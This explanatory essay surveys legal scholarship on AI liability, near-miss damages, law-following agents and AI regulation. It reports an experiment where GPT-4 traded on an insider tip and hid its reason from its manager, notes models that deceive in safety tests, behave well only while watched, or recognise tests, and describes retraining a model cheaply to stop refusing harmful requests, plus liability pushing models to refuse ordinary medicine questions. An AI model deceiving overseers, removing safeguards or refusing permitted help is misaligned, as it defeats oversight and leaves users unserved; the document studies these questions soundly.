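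But insurers are moving away from covering AI-related damage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies. Those are general business policies, and a law that created steady demand could bring in specialist insurers. If it didn't, compulsory insurance could amount to a ban on new frontier models for any developer without enormous capital. Weil accepts that such a developer could not release its model.

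Many scholars favour strict liability because AI systems are so opaque that victims will struggle to prove fault. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University who works on the American Law Institute's AI liability project, argues that these scholars have left out the cost of insuring the same injury twice. If a patient needs surgery because a medical chatbot gave her bad advice, her health insurance already covers the operation. Under strict liability, the developer would also buy liability insurance that covers it, and would raise its prices to pay the premium. Strict liability would greatly increase the number of injuries insured twice. Even if it made AI somewhat safer, the people it protects could lose more through higher prices than they gained in safety.

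This is a serious objection to strict liability for everyday injuries, including near misses, which a victim's own insurer treats like any other everyday injury. It has less force for a catastrophe, which would overwhelm health and life insurers too and leave little useful cover to duplicate. It also doesn't apply directly to punitive damages, because patients don't insure themselves against the risk that an accident might have been worse. A legislature that took both arguments seriously could limit strict liability to the most dangerous models and leave ordinary chatbot injuries to negligence.

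### Due process, estimates and the state as insurer

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that Weil's punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution, which limits how far punitive damages can exceed ordinary compensation. In the clinical trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary compensation. Courts also require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and a developer may have shown neither.

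Weil agrees that these barriers are formidable, but argues that punitive damages exist partly because ordinary compensation can deter too little, and that his proposal serves that purpose. He also argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement. Neither could override the federal Constitution, though. The near misses that matter most, where the victim's loss is small but the danger was huge, also have the most extreme ratios of punitive to compensatory damages.

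Trout also expects juries' estimates to be improvised and to vary widely. The signal to developers would then be so unclear that they might think it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safety research. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk, including regulation, relies on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. He told AXRP that juries' estimates needn't be precise as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay.

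That answer is reasonable, but the jury has a subtle task. It must estimate the danger as a sensible developer would have seen it before release, and it can treat the accident only as evidence of what the developer should have known. People are bad at setting aside what they have since learned, so a jury that has just heard from a hundred injured patients might well overestimate how dangerous the release would have looked beforehand.

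Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort, as it does for terrorism and nuclear power. Developers training models above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. In Trout's worked example, the fee is about $100 million. The government would collect the fee whether near misses were common or rare, which avoids the main weakness of Weil's scheme. The fees could help fund safety research.

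The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, anyone who expects most of the others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a company's own answers when setting that company's fee.

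Weil preferred liability to a tax on risk because, he argued, the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide is fairly easy to estimate but the risk added by one decision at an AI company is not, whereas courts can often trace an actual injury to a particular system. Trout's survey is meant to solve that measurement problem, but it may not. One published survey put the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5 per cent, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts it above 50 per cent, and a single fee would have to average over such disagreements. Trout also criticises American nuclear fees because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run it more carefully. A fee based mainly on computing power could have the same defect unless the survey distinguished careful developers from careless ones.

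Both figures on extinction come from *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025), which proposes that the rest of the industry should pay when a developer cannot. Ben Gil Friedman published it as a third-year law student. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which would give companies a reason to watch one another and share safety tools. Ten companies that could each pay $10 billion would raise the limit in the worked example to $100 billion, and the scheme would work for near misses as rare as 1 in 1,000. One objection is that a company might take more risks if its rivals covered part of the bill. Friedman replies that the others would pay only after the responsible company had run out of money, and that under current law the public already bears the losses a bankrupt company can't pay.

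### Liability or regulation?

In 2024 Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued on Lawfare that tort law should mainly fill gaps until governments could regulate frontier AI properly. Weil replied that liability should be central, with regulation filling the gaps. He also wrote "Instrument Choice in AI Governance", an article on choosing between policy tools.

In Weil's summary, the three doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms, which is the problem near-miss damages are meant to solve. They also thought that courts might develop the law too slowly, and that some developers would carelessly press ahead whatever the legal risk. Weil replies that a legislature could announce the rules in advance and require insurance. He also thinks regulators know less about frontier models than the companies do.

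The three suggested the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a possible model. It capped the liability of American nuclear operators, required them to insure up to the cap, and left the public to bear any losses above it. Weil thinks this arrangement makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. He wants AI developers to keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes, because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody yet knows how to do that for very capable AI.

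Their worry that strict liability would hinder innovation has proved harder to settle. Weil argues that a developer facing the full cost of its risks would hold back only when the risks exceeded the benefits, and that the government can subsidise benefits the developer doesn't capture. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the developer trains its model to answer particular questions. Suppose users ask about safe doses of a common medicine, and a few of them use the answers to harm themselves. If the developer must pay every time, it will train the model to refuse, however large its subsidy. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unreasonable. This objection seems strong for everyday information but weaker for requests such as help with designing a virus, which most people would want the model to refuse.

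Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability works badly when a company is too small to pay for the harm it causes. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause $200 billion of harm, and gives the costs and risks of three safety programmes. The last three columns of the table are calculated from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability | The same under negligence, if the advanced programme counts as reasonable care | Expected cost to everyone |
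|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, a purely self-interested company buys the basic programme, because it can never lose more than $5 billion. Negligence works better, because the company buys the advanced programme to avoid all liability. But neither rule leads it to buy the comprehensive programme, which is best for everyone. If the court insisted on that one, the company would save money by choosing the basic programme and risking bankruptcy. Adding Weil's punitive damages to strict liability would make the comprehensive programme the cheapest choice, but only if the chance of a near miss were roughly 7 per cent or more. A regulator could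 require the comprehensive programme, provided the regulator knew that it worked.

Ramakrishnan warns that liability can also make companies less willing to learn about their own risks. For example, releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download is riskier than keeping the model on the company's own servers, but it leaves victims of an attack with no usage logs to show which model the attacker used. A company already facing ruinous damages might also take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan suggests two measures for legislatures to consider, though he doubts they would be enough: extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harms, and personal liability for directors who hire no independent investigators before a catastrophe.

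Ramakrishnan has become more favourable to regulation. In a September 2024 newspaper article, he wrote that detailed rules might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought those capabilities were emerging. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are also sceptical of relying on lawsuits and insurers. Ramakrishnan says their longer article, which draws on the history of cybersecurity, takes a view broadly similar to his own.

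Others want less liability. Kevin Frazier, who had earlier helped seek funding for an AI safety symposium, supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules. He argued that a patchwork of state liability laws would stifle innovation and hurt small developers, and that it was too early to rely on tort law while norms for AI were still forming. Weil (2025) answered in *The Case for AI Liability* that a moratorium would remove emerging accountability without replacing it.

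Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree less in practice than their argument over a "centrepiece" suggests. Weil told AXRP that some safety rules might well be worth having, as long as the statute stated that they did not displace lawsuits. Ramakrishnan wants regulation and would keep negligence liability alongside it. The evidence now favours putting regulation first, as Ramakrishnan does. Several companies already have models with dangerous capabilities, while damages for near misses would need new legislation or years of litigation. Near misses would then have to be common enough for the damages to deter companies adequately.

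In *The limits of liability*, Weil himself lists many things liability cannot do. It won't produce enough safety research, because any company can copy the results without paying for them. It cannot deal with election interference, or with a developer that publishes details of its model and so speeds up a race in which somebody else causes the harm. A foreign developer may have no assets for an American court to seize. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and officials respond more to politics than to damages. Weil suggests restraining governments that use AI by building systems that refuse to break the law.

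## What does it mean to design AI that follows the law?

A law-following AI is an AI agent designed to refuse to break the law, even when its user orders it to. Weil suggests this design for governments that liability can't restrain. The term also refers to the policy proposal that governments should require the design in some settings. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, argues that AI agents in high-stakes jobs should be built to obey the law. Ramakrishnan is the same scholar who defends negligence against Weil, and the other three work at LawAI.

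The idea is much older than the article. Isaac Asimov wrote fictional laws for robots in 1942, and legal scholars have discussed law-abiding machines since at least the 1990s. Most of them imagined programmers translating a few rules into code, and many doubted this could work, because the law is full of words like "reasonable" that nobody can reduce to a formula. O'Keefe set out his own version in 2022 in a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. He argued that a very capable agent that simply did what its user wanted would break the law by default.

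The objection that computers can't understand law is much weaker than it was. By 2025, language models could read statutes and cases without anyone first translating them into code. On LegalBench, a standard set of legal tasks, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82 per cent of the time, although models recalled the rules correctly only 59 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025, according to LawAI's workshop proceedings.

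### Henchmen and law-following agents

O'Keefe and colleagues compare two agents that are equally loyal to their users. The first, which they call an AI henchman, cares about the law only because breaking it could get its user into trouble. It obeys when the likely consequences are too serious, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, and breaks the law when it expects to get away with it. The second, a law-following agent, refuses to do illegal things because they are illegal, whatever the chance of getting caught.

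In one of their stories, criminals order an agent to find people in an online chat group who have just made money from cryptocurrency, and to extort them. The agent picks a 16-year-old who has turned $1,000 into more than $100,000. It works out who he is from an old email address, makes fake pornographic images of him and threatens to send them to everyone he knows unless he hands over 90 per cent of his coins, which he does within the day. A law-following agent would have refused the criminals' order.

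AI henchmen would also make better accomplices than people do. They wouldn't betray their users in exchange for a lighter sentence, and their users could erase their memories. A henchman might hide its crimes from its user so the user could honestly deny knowing about them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect strong demand for such agents unless the law intervenes, because each refusal makes an agent less useful to its user.

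An agent may also break the law when its user is honest, because developers cannot yet reliably make agents do what their users intend. Many of the routes to catastrophe that worry the field involve serious crimes, such as building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. An agent that reliably refused to commit these crimes would block some of those routes. But O'Keefe and colleagues say ordinary lawbreaking is enough to make their case, even without any risk of human extinction.

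Developers could instead train agents to follow moral principles, and to some extent they already do. The problem is that the developers choose the principles. In 2024 Google tried to make its Gemini image generator produce more varied pictures of people, and the generator responded to a request for German soldiers of 1943 with a racially diverse group. Critics thought Google was imposing its politics. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law has a better claim than developers' principles to override a user's wishes, because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle what it means. They don't think law should be the only constraint, and it can't be, since a great deal of cruel behaviour is legal.

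### Duties without rights

The law now places duties on people and on organisations such as companies, and an AI agent is neither. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a new category, the "legal actor", which can act and owes duties but, unlike a legal person such as a human being or a company, need not have any rights. The law already separates rights from duties for newborn babies, who have rights but practically no duties because they can't reason about what they owe to others. An AI agent that can read a statute and adjust its behaviour could have duties without rights. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the main historical precedent for imposing duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model.

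They use an example to answer the objection that an AI system is only a tool. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that its holder was about to commit murder and could retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

In practice, the penalties would fall on people. For example, a legislature could require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, or make it an offence to knowingly possess one that doesn't. In the most dangerous settings, anyone who wanted to use an agent would first have to show that it follows the law.

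Many legal duties also depend on a state of mind. A false statement usually counts as fraud only if the speaker knew it was false or didn't care whether it was. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can know anything, but O'Keefe and colleagues think courts could decide cases without settling that question, since courts already infer people's intentions from outward evidence. For an AI agent, the evidence could include its instructions, the information it received, and the reasoning that many models write out before they act, although that reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused the action. A legislature could also drop the state-of-mind requirement and forbid agents to make any false statement to obtain property.

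Participants at LawAI's August 2025 workshop in Cambridge criticised the new category. Some feared that talk of an agent's duties would distract from its developer. Others thought that duties without any rights would be unworkable, because a fair hearing on whether an agent broke the law might require giving the agent a lawyer, a right of appeal and some defences. LawAI's proceedings concede the second point and leave the list of rights to future work. Peter Salib wanted to go much further and give AI systems property rights.

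The category may be less essential than the article makes it seem. Kolt and colleagues note that developers could train an agent to behave as if human law applied to it, whether or not it does. A company could already do that without any new statute. Legal duties would matter mainly for compelling companies and governments that didn't want to train their agents this way.

### Why government agents worry them most

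O'Keefe and colleagues are not sure exactly which laws an agent should follow. They prioritise basic tort law and the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and care less about specialised rules. They are also unsure whether the law should require law-following agents in ordinary business, but are much more confident that it should in government.

One reason is that human officials can refuse illegal orders. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and an official who commits a crime may go to prison. A president who wants to become a dictator needs many soldiers, police officers and clerks to cooperate, and some of them won't. If AI systems that obey illegal orders did those jobs, the president would need far fewer people to cooperate.

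In one of the article's stories, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI hacking agents to kill her opponent. They seize control of his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. In 2024 the US Supreme Court gave presidents wide immunity from prosecution, and dissenting justices warned that it might cover an order like this one. The killing would still be illegal even if nobody could prosecute the president for ordering it. A law-following agent would therefore refuse an order that a henchman would carry out because of the president's immunity.

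In a less dramatic example, a prisoner will lose his sight unless he takes a medicine every day. He insults a guard, and the warden punishes him by forging a doctor's note that stops the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may get nothing. The statute allows suits only against a "person", which the agent is not. The medical staff believed the note was real, and some states are almost completely immune from lawsuits in their own courts.

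A legislature could fix part of this by letting the prisoner sue the state, though money would not restore his sight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest something similar for federal agencies. They also consider banning governments from using AI agents but doubt that a ban would be wise. Citizens would miss out on better public services, rival countries might use AI agents anyway, and officials may need trustworthy AI systems to supervise the ones that private companies build.

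Workshop participants disagreed about how well liability would control private companies, but according to LawAI's proceedings, few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human agents.

### An order that is probably unlawful

The stories above involve obvious crimes, but most disputes about government power are less clear. Suppose a state official orders an AI agent to stop housing payments to 10,000 people flagged by a fraud-detection program, and to offer them hearings only afterwards. American courts have required a hearing first for some benefits and not for others. Suppose also that no court has ruled on this one. The agent reads the precedents and estimates an 80 per cent chance that a court would hold the order unlawful.

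A henchman would consider only what might happen to the official, which is probably very little. American officials are generally immune from damages unless they violate a clearly established right, and a right is not clearly established if courts are still unsure about it. The henchman would therefore stop the payments, and some families could lose their homes before a judge hears the case.

A law-following agent has to decide what to do about the remaining 20 per cent. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent should perhaps be free to run some legal risk, and they treat the right amount as a question for research. One way to set it is to compare the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the order is unlawful, H the harm from carrying out an unlawful order, and D the harm from refusing a lawful one. Obeying costs p × H on average and refusing costs (1 − p) × D, so the agent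 should refuse when:

**p > D ÷ (D + H)**

If wrongly stopping the payments is nine times as bad as wrongly delaying the fraud crackdown, the threshold for refusing is a 10 per cent chance that the order is illegal, and the agent refuses. If the delay is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 per cent, and the agent carries out an order it believes is probably illegal. Someone has to choose these weights, and an official who could do so could make the agent obey almost any order.

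Besides obeying or refusing, the agent could propose holding the hearings first, which would give the official most of what she wants, or consult a human lawyer, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for hard cases. But a government lawyer works for the same government as the official, who would only need to find a compliant one if the agent had to accept the lawyer's opinion. If the agent may reject the opinion, it can block an elected government's policy on a question that no court has decided, and if its estimates are accurate, it will be wrong in one out of five such cases. A legislature could narrow the problem by requiring the agent to wait for a judge whenever an order would do serious and irreversible harm.

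Even the 80 per cent figure rests on a disputed idea of what law is. LawAI's proceedings discuss agents that judge legality by predicting what a court would do, and note that prediction isn't enough, because legal decisions also need reasons people can examine and contest. Prediction also has weaknesses in government work, because many unlawful acts never reach a court, and a government that appointed friendlier judges would change the prediction without changing the statute.

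### What the workshop disagreed about

LawAI published the proceedings in May 2026. They record disagreements instead of presenting a consensus, which makes them more useful than most conference reports.

Several participants worried about enforcing the law too thoroughly. Legislators write many rules on the assumption that officials will enforce them only some of the time, and people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support. Zurich, for instance, scrapped a speed camera after it issued millions in fines. If every agent obeyed every rule exactly, rules that nobody meant to apply strictly would become binding. The proceedings conclude that less than perfect obedience is probably best, at least for many laws. That seems right for parking rules but not for murder, so designers would need to rank laws by importance, a choice that legislatures usually leave to police and prosecutors.

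An agent could also break one law while trying to uphold another. Suppose it learns in training that men commit more violent crime than women, and starts refusing requests from men that it would grant to women. That might be unlawful discrimination, even though nobody instructed the agent to consider sex.

Scholars also disagreed about how to apply the standard of reasonable care to an AI agent. Yonathan Arbel compared language models' judgments of reasonableness with those of human jurors. When jurors decide whether someone was careless to skip a precaution, they give more weight to how common the precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness, although most scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more. The models did the same. In other comparisons, some models' judgments differed from people's.

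Matching people may be too low a standard for a machine that can outperform them. Mihailis Diamantis would call an AI system unreasonable if it causes injuries more often than the average for all people and AI systems doing the same activity. If that average is four injuries per million deliveries, an AI system that causes five per million fails the test. The standard would become stricter as AI systems improved and took over more of the work.

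A more basic challenge came from scholars who prefer fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty that a trustee owes to a beneficiary. An agent could owe these duties to several groups at once, perhaps even to the general public, and would have to balance them. Supporters argue that this describes an agent's situation more realistically than a single user giving orders within legal limits. But it would also give the agent much more discretion, which could be dangerous in a government office. An agent that weighs the public interest against its user's instructions is harder to predict than one that refuses to commit crimes.

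### The wider programme of legal alignment

Law-following AI is one part of what Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment. Their survey shows how much else researchers might take from law, but O'Keefe co-wrote it, so it is not an independent endorsement of his idea. The survey sets out three directions for research, each with a worked example.

| What AI takes from law | Example | What a test could measure |
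|---|---|---|
| The rules themselves | A coding agent builds a website without copying pictures or text that it has no permission to use | How often the agent uses copyrighted material, and whether it asks for permission |
| Methods of interpretation | A system whose instructions include "respect privacy" receives a request to unmask anonymous social media accounts | Whether it considers similar past cases and the purpose of the instruction |
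| Legal relationships and institutions | A personal assistant handles money within the limits its user has set, avoids conflicts of interest and asks when unsure | How often it exceeds its authority, and how often it asks for clarification |

Research on legal interpretation could help even AI companies with no interest in making their models obey statutes. AI companies already write long documents in ordinary language about how their models should behave, and those documents, like statutes, contain vague and conflicting principles. Judges have long used standard rules, called canons of construction, to interpret unclear texts. Kolt and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Luxi He and others that applied such canons to the principles in an AI company's constitution. The researchers also tried to make the principles less ambiguous by borrowing from the way government agencies refine their regulations.

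OpenAI's published rules require its models to comply with applicable laws. Anthropic's original constitution for its Claude models drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but the revised version doesn't incorporate either text.

### Treaties and the law of war

Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi extend the idea to agreements between countries in *Treaty-Following AI*, a LawAI working paper from 2025. A treaty-following agent would serve its government but refuse actions that would break a particular treaty. If two countries promised not to attack each other's power grids, for example, each could build the promise into its military hacking agents. O'Keefe had already argued in his 2022 posts that lawless agents would weaken the agreements that keep rivals at peace.

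This could make treaties more credible, since countries often break them when it suits them. It would work only if each side could keep checking what the other's agents were designed to do, because a government could retrain its agents in secret. Few armed forces would let a rival inspect their systems that closely. The idea therefore seems more promising for trade or environmental agreements, where inspection reveals less, than for the military agreements that matter most to catastrophic risk.

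Lawyers have argued for years about whether autonomous weapons can obey the law of war, and the Cambridge workshop devoted a session to the question. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but states have never agreed on a way to calculate that. A weapon that is too permissive kills civilians, while one that is too cautious may refuse to fire on a lawful target and leave its own side's soldiers exposed. The law of war mostly regulates how armies use weapons rather than how they design them, although it bans some types outright, such as biological weapons. LawAI's proceedings suggest that design rules make most sense where commanders cannot supervise a weapon closely enough to keep its use lawful.

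### Unjust, vague and conflicting laws

An agent that follows the law will follow bad laws too. Kolt and colleagues say that a properly aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find cases such as an exploitative tax law much harder. If agents obey only some laws, the law no longer applies equally to everyone, and whoever trains the agents decides which laws they obey. One answer is to have agents follow international human rights law where national law violates it.

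The objection is weaker where an unjust law permits something terrible, because the developer of a law-following agent can also make it refuse legal acts that are immoral. The conflict arises when the law forbids a good act, such as hiding refugees, or commands a bad one. In a dictatorship this could happen constantly, and the argument from democratic legitimacy wouldn't apply. Law-following agents would also give little protection against a leader who changed the law before seizing power. They are best at stopping people who can't get their plans passed by a legislature or upheld by a court.

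The vagueness of law is a limited problem because every alternative is vague too. "Do not commit fraud" is unclear in borderline cases, but "do what's good for humanity" is much less clear, and no court exists to interpret it. A subtler danger is that an agent could follow the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. Kolt and colleagues worry that very capable systems could discover loopholes that no human lawyer has noticed. People have always exploited loopholes, but AI systems could find them faster than legislatures can close them.

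Conflicts between countries' laws may be harder to resolve. An agent's user, developer and servers may be in three countries, and the people it affects in a fourth. An American court might order a company to hand over records that European privacy law forbids it to send abroad. Lawyers have rules for deciding which country's law applies, and Kolt and colleagues suggest giving agents those rules along with regularly updated databases of national law. But those rules also differ between countries, and sometimes every available action is illegal somewhere. The problem is smaller for an AI agent working for a government, since its own country's law will usually govern what it does.

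### Would the agents really obey?

Katalina Hernandez Delgado raises the main technical objection in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). She accepts that something can owe legal duties without being a full legal person, and identifies existing legal entities with very limited rights and duties. But she doubts whether developers can make obedience last. In safety tests, capable models have deceived people and broken explicit prohibitions. An agent might therefore obey the law during testing and break it once supervision weakens, in which case a certificate of good behaviour would give officials false confidence.

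O'Keefe and colleagues agree that current training methods offer no strong guarantee that AI agents will follow the law. They use this to argue that agents won't do so by default, but it is an equally strong objection to a law requiring them to. A legislature can demand a law-following agent before anyone knows how to build a reliable one. A strict test before deployment would then keep agents out of sensitive government work, which may be good, while a lax test would let unreliable agents in with official approval.

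There is little direct evidence on how often models obey the law. Most legal tests measure skill, and a model that earns an A+ in criminal law could still commit fraud. Kolt and colleagues list several tests of compliance, but some cover only narrow areas, such as the EU's data protection and AI laws. In one of the clearer warnings, an experiment published in 2024, Jérémy Scheurer and others had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio and gave it a tip about a coming merger. The model knew that the company's managers disapproved of insider trading, but it traded on the tip and then hid the real reason from its manager. The experiment shows that a model can know a rule and break it anyway, but GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models do this.

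Kolt and colleagues want their realistic tests to compare agents with people doing the same work. They want each trial repeated because a model's behaviour varies between runs, and they want outsiders to run some of the tests because a company can train a model to pass a test it knows. Some models can already recognise a test, which makes all of this harder.

Even a perfect training method wouldn't stop people who don't want a law-following agent, because anyone who can download a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. O'Keefe and colleagues consider technical barriers that would keep AI henchmen off large computing systems, but a small criminal group may not need a large system. A government is easier to bind, because a legislature can control what its agencies buy and auditors can inspect what they run. The proposal is therefore strongest for AI agents used by governments, which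 worry O'Keefe and colleagues most, as long as the officials who give the agents orders can't also retrain them.

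## What do they propose on regulation, constitutional limits and the legal status of AI?

Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that governments should regulate AI as a technology, starting while companies are still developing it, as well as regulating particular uses. They begin with an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took a model that had cost Meta an estimated $5 million to train and spent about $200 retraining it to stop refusing harmful requests. The retrained model gave step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus, though Arbel, Tokson and Lin note that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon.

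### Regulating before harm occurs

Noam Kolt makes a related argument in "Algorithmic Black Swans" (2024). A black swan is a rare event with extreme consequences that few people expected, such as a pandemic or a financial crash. Governments plan for disasters in public health and finance, and Covid showed how much harm poor planning can do. Kolt argues that AI needs similar preparation because it could distort what people believe and weaken political institutions. Such harm is another externality of the kind Weil describes. Kolt thought the main proposals of the time, including the EU's AI Act, focused on more immediate harms. He offers five principles for "algorithmic preparedness".

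Preparation for an unforeseen event is hard to turn into a rule. A regulator can require monitoring and emergency drills, but it can't test a model for a danger that nobody has thought of. The gap Kolt identified has also narrowed, because the final AI Act places special duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

Arbel and colleagues give more specific reasons for regulating early. Models acquire abilities that nobody programmed. For example, OpenAI trained ChatGPT on language, and users later found that it could play chess well. Models are also easy to copy. Meta's Llama 2 is a file of about 140 gigabytes, which fits on most modern smartphones. Finally, AI systems increasingly pursue goals by themselves, and nobody has solved the alignment problem.

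Arbel and colleagues want rules that apply to AI developers before anyone knows how their models will be used. A rule about uses, by contrast, might require a hospital to test its diagnostic chatbot. They accept that the benefits of AI could be enormous, but they favour precaution because neither the benefits nor the dangers are certain. They would combine oversight before harm occurs with lawsuits and international agreements.

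*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), by contrast, defends "doing less" and relying on the common law, the general rules that judges develop case by case. It argues that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting laws protect established companies and discourage experiments.

Like Weil's damages for near misses, that approach works badly if the first case is a pandemic. Rules about uses may also come too late, because nobody can control every use of a model that anyone can download. Arbel and colleagues therefore have the better argument about the most dangerous models. Their proposal is harder to defend for AI in general, because the same model may write birthday poems and plan laboratory experiments, and a rule strict enough for the experiments could make using the model for poems needlessly expensive.

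### Radical optionality

Arbel and colleagues see uncertainty as a reason for precaution. Two LawAI researchers, Winter and Bullock, instead propose in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that governments avoid strict rules for now and build up their ability to write good ones later. LawAI made this approach the emphasis of its work in 2026.

Winter and Bullock assume that AI may arrive within ten years that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also assume that governments will inevitably have to oversee it to some degree, because it would have major military uses, and that building the capacity to do so takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists. The proposal is radical mainly in how much governments would spend. Winter and Bullock think a measure with only a 5 per cent chance of helping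 would easily justify its financial cost.

They propose reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, better security for model weights, and higher pay for government experts. They also want legal definitions that an agency can update. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. An essay published by Lawfare (2025) praised this threshold because very few startups spend that much. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. A legislature would have to pass a new statute to change the threshold, which could take many months. An agency could change it much faster, but then unelected officials would decide which companies the law covers.

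Reporting duties also keep options open, by informing officials of what is happening. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI informed both the European AI Office and the public after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The title continues "If We're Lucky", a warning against assuming that the Act guarantees such reports.

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) uses finance theory to argue for passing fewer AI laws. A legislature that postpones a law may learn something useful before committing to it, as an investor may by postponing a purchase. But waiting is valuable only if the legislature can still act in time, so Winter and Bullock want governments to spend heavily while they wait.

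Critics who want strict rules now, such as a licence for every powerful model, think the approach delays protection people already need. Winter and Bullock reply that governments predict technology badly. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They also argue that restrictions in democracies could leave the research to authoritarian states. People who want stricter laws, they add, can support the modest measures in the meantime.

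These replies don't fully answer the critics. If it takes years to build an agency, it may also take years to pass a statute, and Winter and Bullock point out that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023. A government that waited for clear evidence of danger could end up well informed but without the legal power to act. It would help if, as Winter and Bullock suggest, a legislature passed a rule now that took effect only after a specified event, such as the discovery that a model can design a dangerous virus. They mention such rules only briefly, but without them radical optionality depends on a legislature acting quickly once the danger is clear.

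### Which parts of an AI system should be open?

American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, complain that journalists call them all "AI legislation", whether they concern deepfakes or rogue systems. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, makes a similar complaint about openness in "Unbundling AI Openness", written with Parth Nobel and Chinmayi Sharma.

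Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that the usual practice of calling a model either open or closed comes from ordinary software and doesn't suit AI. An AI system has many components, including computing power, training data and weights, and different people control them. Each component can be more or less open, and opening it helps with some goals while harming others. They call this differential openness. For example, a company could let outside researchers inspect its training data for private medical records while keeping its weights secret. Publishing the weights would also help startups and independent researchers, but it would let anyone repeat the $200 influenza experiment, and the company could never take the weights back.

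This is clearly better than arguing about whether "open AI" is good, but the components aren't independent. Even if a model's weights are secret, a detailed account of its data and training methods could still help a rival rebuild it. A regulator would therefore have to judge combinations of components, which is much harder than judging each one separately.

### Are a model's outputs protected speech?

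The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and could block some safety laws. For example, a state might forbid AI companies to release models that produce instructions for making a deadly virus. If those instructions are protected speech, the ban restricts speech because of its content, and a court would usually uphold it only if the state had a compelling reason and no less restrictive rule would work.

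Peter Salib argues in "AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech" (2024) that the First Amendment doesn't protect AI outputs, because nobody with constitutional rights is communicating through them. The model has no such rights. Its developer built it to produce almost any text, so a particular answer doesn't express the developer's opinion. The answer isn't the user's speech either, since she only asked a question and didn't know what the answer would be.

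Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson reached the opposite conclusion in "Freedom of Speech and AI Output" (2023). They rely mainly on users' rights to read what a model produces and to use it in their own writing. The Supreme Court supported a right to receive information in 1965, when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The ruling did not depend on whether the foreign authors had rights. This is a serious difficulty for Salib, because a reader may value a model's explanation of a war as much as a foreign pamphlet about it.

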